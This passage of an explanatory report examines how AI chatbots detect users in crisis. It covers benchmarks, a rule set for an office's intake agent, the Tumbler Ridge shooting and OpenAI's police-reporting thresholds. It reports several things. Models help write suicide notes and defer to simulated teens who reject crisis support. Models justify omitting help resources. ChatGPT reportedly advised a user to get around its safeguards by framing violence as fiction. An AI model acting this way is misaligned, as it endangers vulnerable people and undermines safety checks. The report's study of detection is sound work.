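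The three studies differ on whether newer models do better, partly because they compare different periods. Transluce tested models released over more than two years and found a large improvement. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared newer and older models in four families, nearly all released within a single year. Overall accuracy rose in two families and fell in two, and recognition of emergencies barely changed. In DistressBench, Muse Spark 1.3 scored lower than version 1.2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5, but only because it returned fewer blank replies. On the conversations that both answered, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse. An office should therefore test each new version before switching to it.

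Models still have trouble detecting subtle signs of risk. Mpathic, a company that AI labs pay for advice, had clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and a separate test on eating disorders. The six models it tested handled explicit risk fairly well but missed indirect clues, such as extreme dieting that the user presented as discipline (Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*). Most of these tests concern mental illness, but many vulnerable people in the invented office are in danger from someone else. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) is closer to what the office would see because it uses posts from Reddit forums on rape, sexual harassment and domestic violence as well as suicide.

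None of these tests measured what happened to real people afterwards.

### Why a model busy with a task can overlook distress

Transluce found that many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with fiction about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and occasionally with farewell notes to relatives. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says in Axios' *Study*. The same reply may urge the user to seek support and supply the note.

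This is likely because the request sets the standard for a good answer. If someone asks for a warmer farewell letter, a warmer letter counts as success, and the reason for the farewell becomes just another detail to include. Training models to be helpful reinforces this tendency. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of Mpathic, told Axios that a model "usually wants to agree with the user".

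Rein and colleagues found that models often don't judge such omissions to be mistakes. They showed each of 22 models its own reply beside another that met a criterion the first had failed. When asked directly, the models could usually identify the reply that met the criterion, but most still judged their own reply better. When the missing item was a source of help, the models explicitly justified leaving it out in 39 percent of their explanations. The experiment can't show whether the clinicians or the models were right, but it suggests that a fixed rule about what happens next will achieve more than an instruction to look out for distress.

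### Who should pull the trigger

The model in the conversation has the most context and can ask a follow-up question. But it also has to carry out the task, and a user can persuade it to change its assessment. Voss reports that in a test by the company Vals AI, chatbots sometimes went along with simulated teenagers who rejected crisis support.

Users should always be able to ask for a person because they know things that software cannot detect, but this option does not help someone who wants to hide a plan.

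A separate classifier has no task to finish and only screens the conversation for danger, but it can screen for the wrong thing. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in up to 7.5 percent of attempts, in a pattern that suggests a filter was blocking answers. DistressBench could not determine whether the developer or an intermediary ran the filter, and the consumer app may not have it. The apparent filter blocked 34.2 percent of the conversations in which someone grew more and more agitated, but only 0.8 percent of those about planning a suicide. The agitated users whose conversations were blocked may also have been in danger, but they received blank replies.

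An office should accept a trigger from any of the three, but a second detector is useful only if it finds vulnerable people the others miss. Suppose the agent has the same error rates as the office's existing trigger, so it misses 40 vulnerable people a month, and the office adds an equally accurate classifier. If their errors are independent, the classifier finds 32 of those 40 people and adds about 466 needless referrals. Adding it is just worthwhile, because 6.4 percent of the added referrals are vulnerable people, above the office's threshold of 5 percent. If the classifier is a copy of the agent's model reading the same message, it may find only 10 of the 40. With the same number of needless referrals, the share falls to 2.1 percent. The classifier would have to find at least 25 of the people the agent missed to meet the threshold.

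To make the classifier's errors differ from the agent's, the office can give it different information and a different task. The agent might get today's message and the form it has to complete, while the classifier gets the whole history and estimates only whether the writer is in danger. The office could also refer a case when at least two of three detectors flag it. With independent errors at the same rates, this would miss about 21 people and cause only 71 needless referrals. But if all three detectors tend to miss the same kind of case, voting would not help, because none of them would flag it.

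### A rule set for the office's agent

Suppose the invented office lets an AI agent handle first contact with applicants. The agent answers messages, books interviews, asks for documents and closes the files of applicants who miss a deadline. The office could give it the following rules, in which the time limits are assumptions.

1. The agent makes an urgent referral at once if a person mentions wanting to die or to hurt someone, describes present danger from another person, or seems to be a child without an adult.
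2. It makes an ordinary referral if a person discloses torture, rape or trafficking, asks for a human, or has a probability of being vulnerable above 5 percent according to either the agent or the classifier. The agent cannot cancel a referral.
3. While a referral is open, the office does not refuse an application, close a file, cancel an interview or record a missed deadline. Steps that can only help, such as booking an interpreter, continue. A specialist must renew the hold every five working days.
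4. The agent tells the person that a human will read the conversation, and when to expect contact. If the concern is suicide, it asks about it directly. It gives a helpline number and repeats it in every reply until somebody takes over. It doesn't ask for details of the trauma, and it doesn't promise secrecy.
5. A referral stays open until a named specialist accepts it. If nobody accepts an urgent case within 10 minutes, it goes to the supervisor on call, and after another 10 minutes to a crisis service that has agreed to take such cases at any hour. If the person describes a suicide attempt in progress, the agent calls an ambulance without waiting. An ordinary referral goes to a supervisor after one working day.
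6. The agent logs the words that caused the referral, which detector fired, the times of the flag, the acceptance and the first contact, what it told the person, which actions it held back, and every override with its reason.

Rule 2 uses the office's usual threshold. Agents increase the need for Rule 3 the most, because closing files and cancelling interviews are the jobs they do fastest. Rule 3 can't stop a legal deadline, so the agent has to include any such date in the handover, along with the person's own words.

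Rule 4 requires asking directly, even though this can seem risky. OpenAI gives its trusted contacts the same advice and cites research that asking people whether they are suicidal does not make suicidal thoughts more likely.

Rule 5 lets the agent call an ambulance but never the police. An unneeded ambulance wastes a crew's time, but police can frighten or injure the person, so a human should decide whether to call them.

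The office should keep the rule 6 log separate from the application file. Otherwise, the officer who decides the claim might treat a disclosure of suicidal thoughts as a sign that the applicant is unreliable. The log also shows how many vulnerable people each detector found on its own.

### Two cases

At 6:10 p.m. on a Friday, a man whose documents are two weeks late writes that he will kill himself tonight. The agent was due to close his file at midnight. It urgently refers his case and suspends the closure. It tells him that a person will phone him, gives him a helpline number, and asks whether he has already hurt himself. He says he has not.

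The specialists have gone home, so nobody accepts the case, and at 6:20 it goes to the supervisor on call. She accepts it at 6:24 and phones the man at 6:27. If she had not accepted it by 6:30, it would have gone to the crisis service. The file stays open over the weekend, and on Monday a specialist decides how much longer the man needs for the documents. Without rule 3, the office would have sent him an automatic closure notice less than six hours after he said he wanted to die.

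The other case is ambiguous. A woman asks the agent to cancel next week's interview, saying she won't be needing it any more, and thanks the agent for its patience. She may have found another way to stay in the country, her husband may be typing, or she may be planning to die. The agent is managing a calendar, so it treats this as an easy request and estimates a 2 percent chance that she is vulnerable. The classifier estimates 8 percent because its input includes last week's messages, in which she asked who would look after her son if anything happened to her.

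The agent makes an ordinary referral, because one estimate above 5 percent is enough. It does not cancel the interview, because that could end her claim. It explains that a colleague will phone to confirm the cancellation and make sure she is all right, and it asks whether she is thinking of ending her life. The referral becomes urgent if she says yes. It stays open even if she says no and mentions a new job in another city, since a woman with a suicide plan or a controlling husband might write the same thing. A specialist phones the next morning and checks that she is alone before asking anything else.

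At 8 percent, 23 of every 25 such calls will go to people who don't need help. The downside is a phone call and a one-day delay to a cancellation. If the office sent the police instead, and their visit did as much harm as 10 ordinary reviews, then by the same reasoning the probability that the person needs help would have to be at least 50 percent.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

The dispute over when an AI company should call the police concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

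In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI confirmed that its automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered whether to refer it to the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning". Van Dort reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. Some wanted to contact the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs.

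The software worked, and so did the transfer to human reviewers. The dispute is about the threshold for the next referral. It is hard to say whether the reviewers misjudged the account without knowing how many similar accounts they saw that month, most of whose owners presumably hurt nobody. But the rule itself was flawed, because "imminent" describes when harm will come, not how likely it is. Someone very likely to attack in eight months could fall below the threshold. The decision to refer a case should depend on the likelihood and size of the harm, and urgency should determine how fast someone acts on it.

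The reviewers' main alternative to calling the police was to ban the account, which meant OpenAI could no longer monitor its owner's activity there and did not put anyone in touch with them. The suspect turned out to have a second account. A better system would include a step between a ban and a police report, such as an assessment by specialists in violent threats who can consult local services.

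OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for notifying the police, promising to report credible threats even when the user names no target or time (Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*). It also promised direct contact with Canadian police and better detection of people who evade bans. A vice president, Ann O'Leary, said the new rules would have led OpenAI to report the account that prompted them (The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*). Judging the rules would also require knowing how many harmless people they lead OpenAI to report.

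The dispute grew in September, when the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were details of the suspect's conversations. The article, which does not describe its sources, said ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. British Columbia's attorney general said she was shocked (The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026)). The federal government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). If the account is accurate, it strongly supports using a separate detector, because a model that helps a user avoid its own safeguards can't be the only means of detecting danger.

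### False alarms that bring the police

Lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police will send officers to more people who were never dangerous. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Suppose 1,000 of them are planning violence, and the software catches 900 but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest. It would flag about 100,000 harmless people, and fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be right. Human review before any police report is therefore essential, and reviewers need enough time to distinguish someone writing fiction from someone planning a shooting.

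Suicidal people need a different route from people who threaten others. OpenAI does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Trained reviewers examine threats to others and may report imminent ones (CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*). This division is sensible because a friend or a crisis counsellor can usually do more for a suicidal person than an armed officer can. It works less well for someone who threatens both themselves and others, or who has no friend to name.

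### Privacy and people who stop disclosing

Monitoring exposes intimate conversations to software and sometimes to strangers. Trusted Contact partly addresses this privacy objection, because users opt in, choose who receives the notice, and know that the contact won't see what they wrote. But reviewers still assess the situation, and people whose accounts are flagged for violence haven't opted in. A company can reduce the intrusion by showing reviewers only the relevant messages, deleting flags that prove wrong, and publishing how often it contacts relatives and the police. The objection is stronger in the invented office, because the organisation that runs the agent will also decide the applicant's claim. Keeping the log separate helps only if applicants know it is separate and believe that.

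People who don't trust the system may stop confiding in it. Suppose 100 suicidal people a month tell the agent how they feel, and it recognises 80 of them. If a new policy of alerting relatives leads 30 of the 100 to keep quiet, even a perfect detector could find only 70. No one has measured how large this effect is for chatbots, but Rottenberg and the children in Prinstein's survey told a chatbot things they were keeping from their families. An office should explain beforehand who may be told what, let people choose the contact where possible, and check whether disclosures fall after a policy change. A fall could also mean that fewer people are in distress, so the office would need to compare it with an independent source such as hospital records.

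### Too few specialists

The last objection is that there will never be enough specialists to take the referrals. The title of a SmarterArticles piece refers to a million crisis chats a week. If each specialist closed 8 cases a day, as in the invented office, reviewing all those chats would take 25,000 full-time specialists. According to DHInsights, the United States could be short of more than 95,000 psychologists and 100,000 mental health counsellors by 2036.

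Most of those chats don't need a psychologist, though. A helpline volunteer, a school nurse or a friend can help many people, and Trusted Contact uses scarce reviewers only to decide whether a friend should check in. Better calibration would help too, since the chatbots in the triage benchmark exaggerated the urgency of most cases that could have waited a week. A company that offers its chatbot to a billion people can afford to hire more reviewers for the cases that remain. If it doesn't, it should tell users plainly that a flagged conversation may not reach a person that night.
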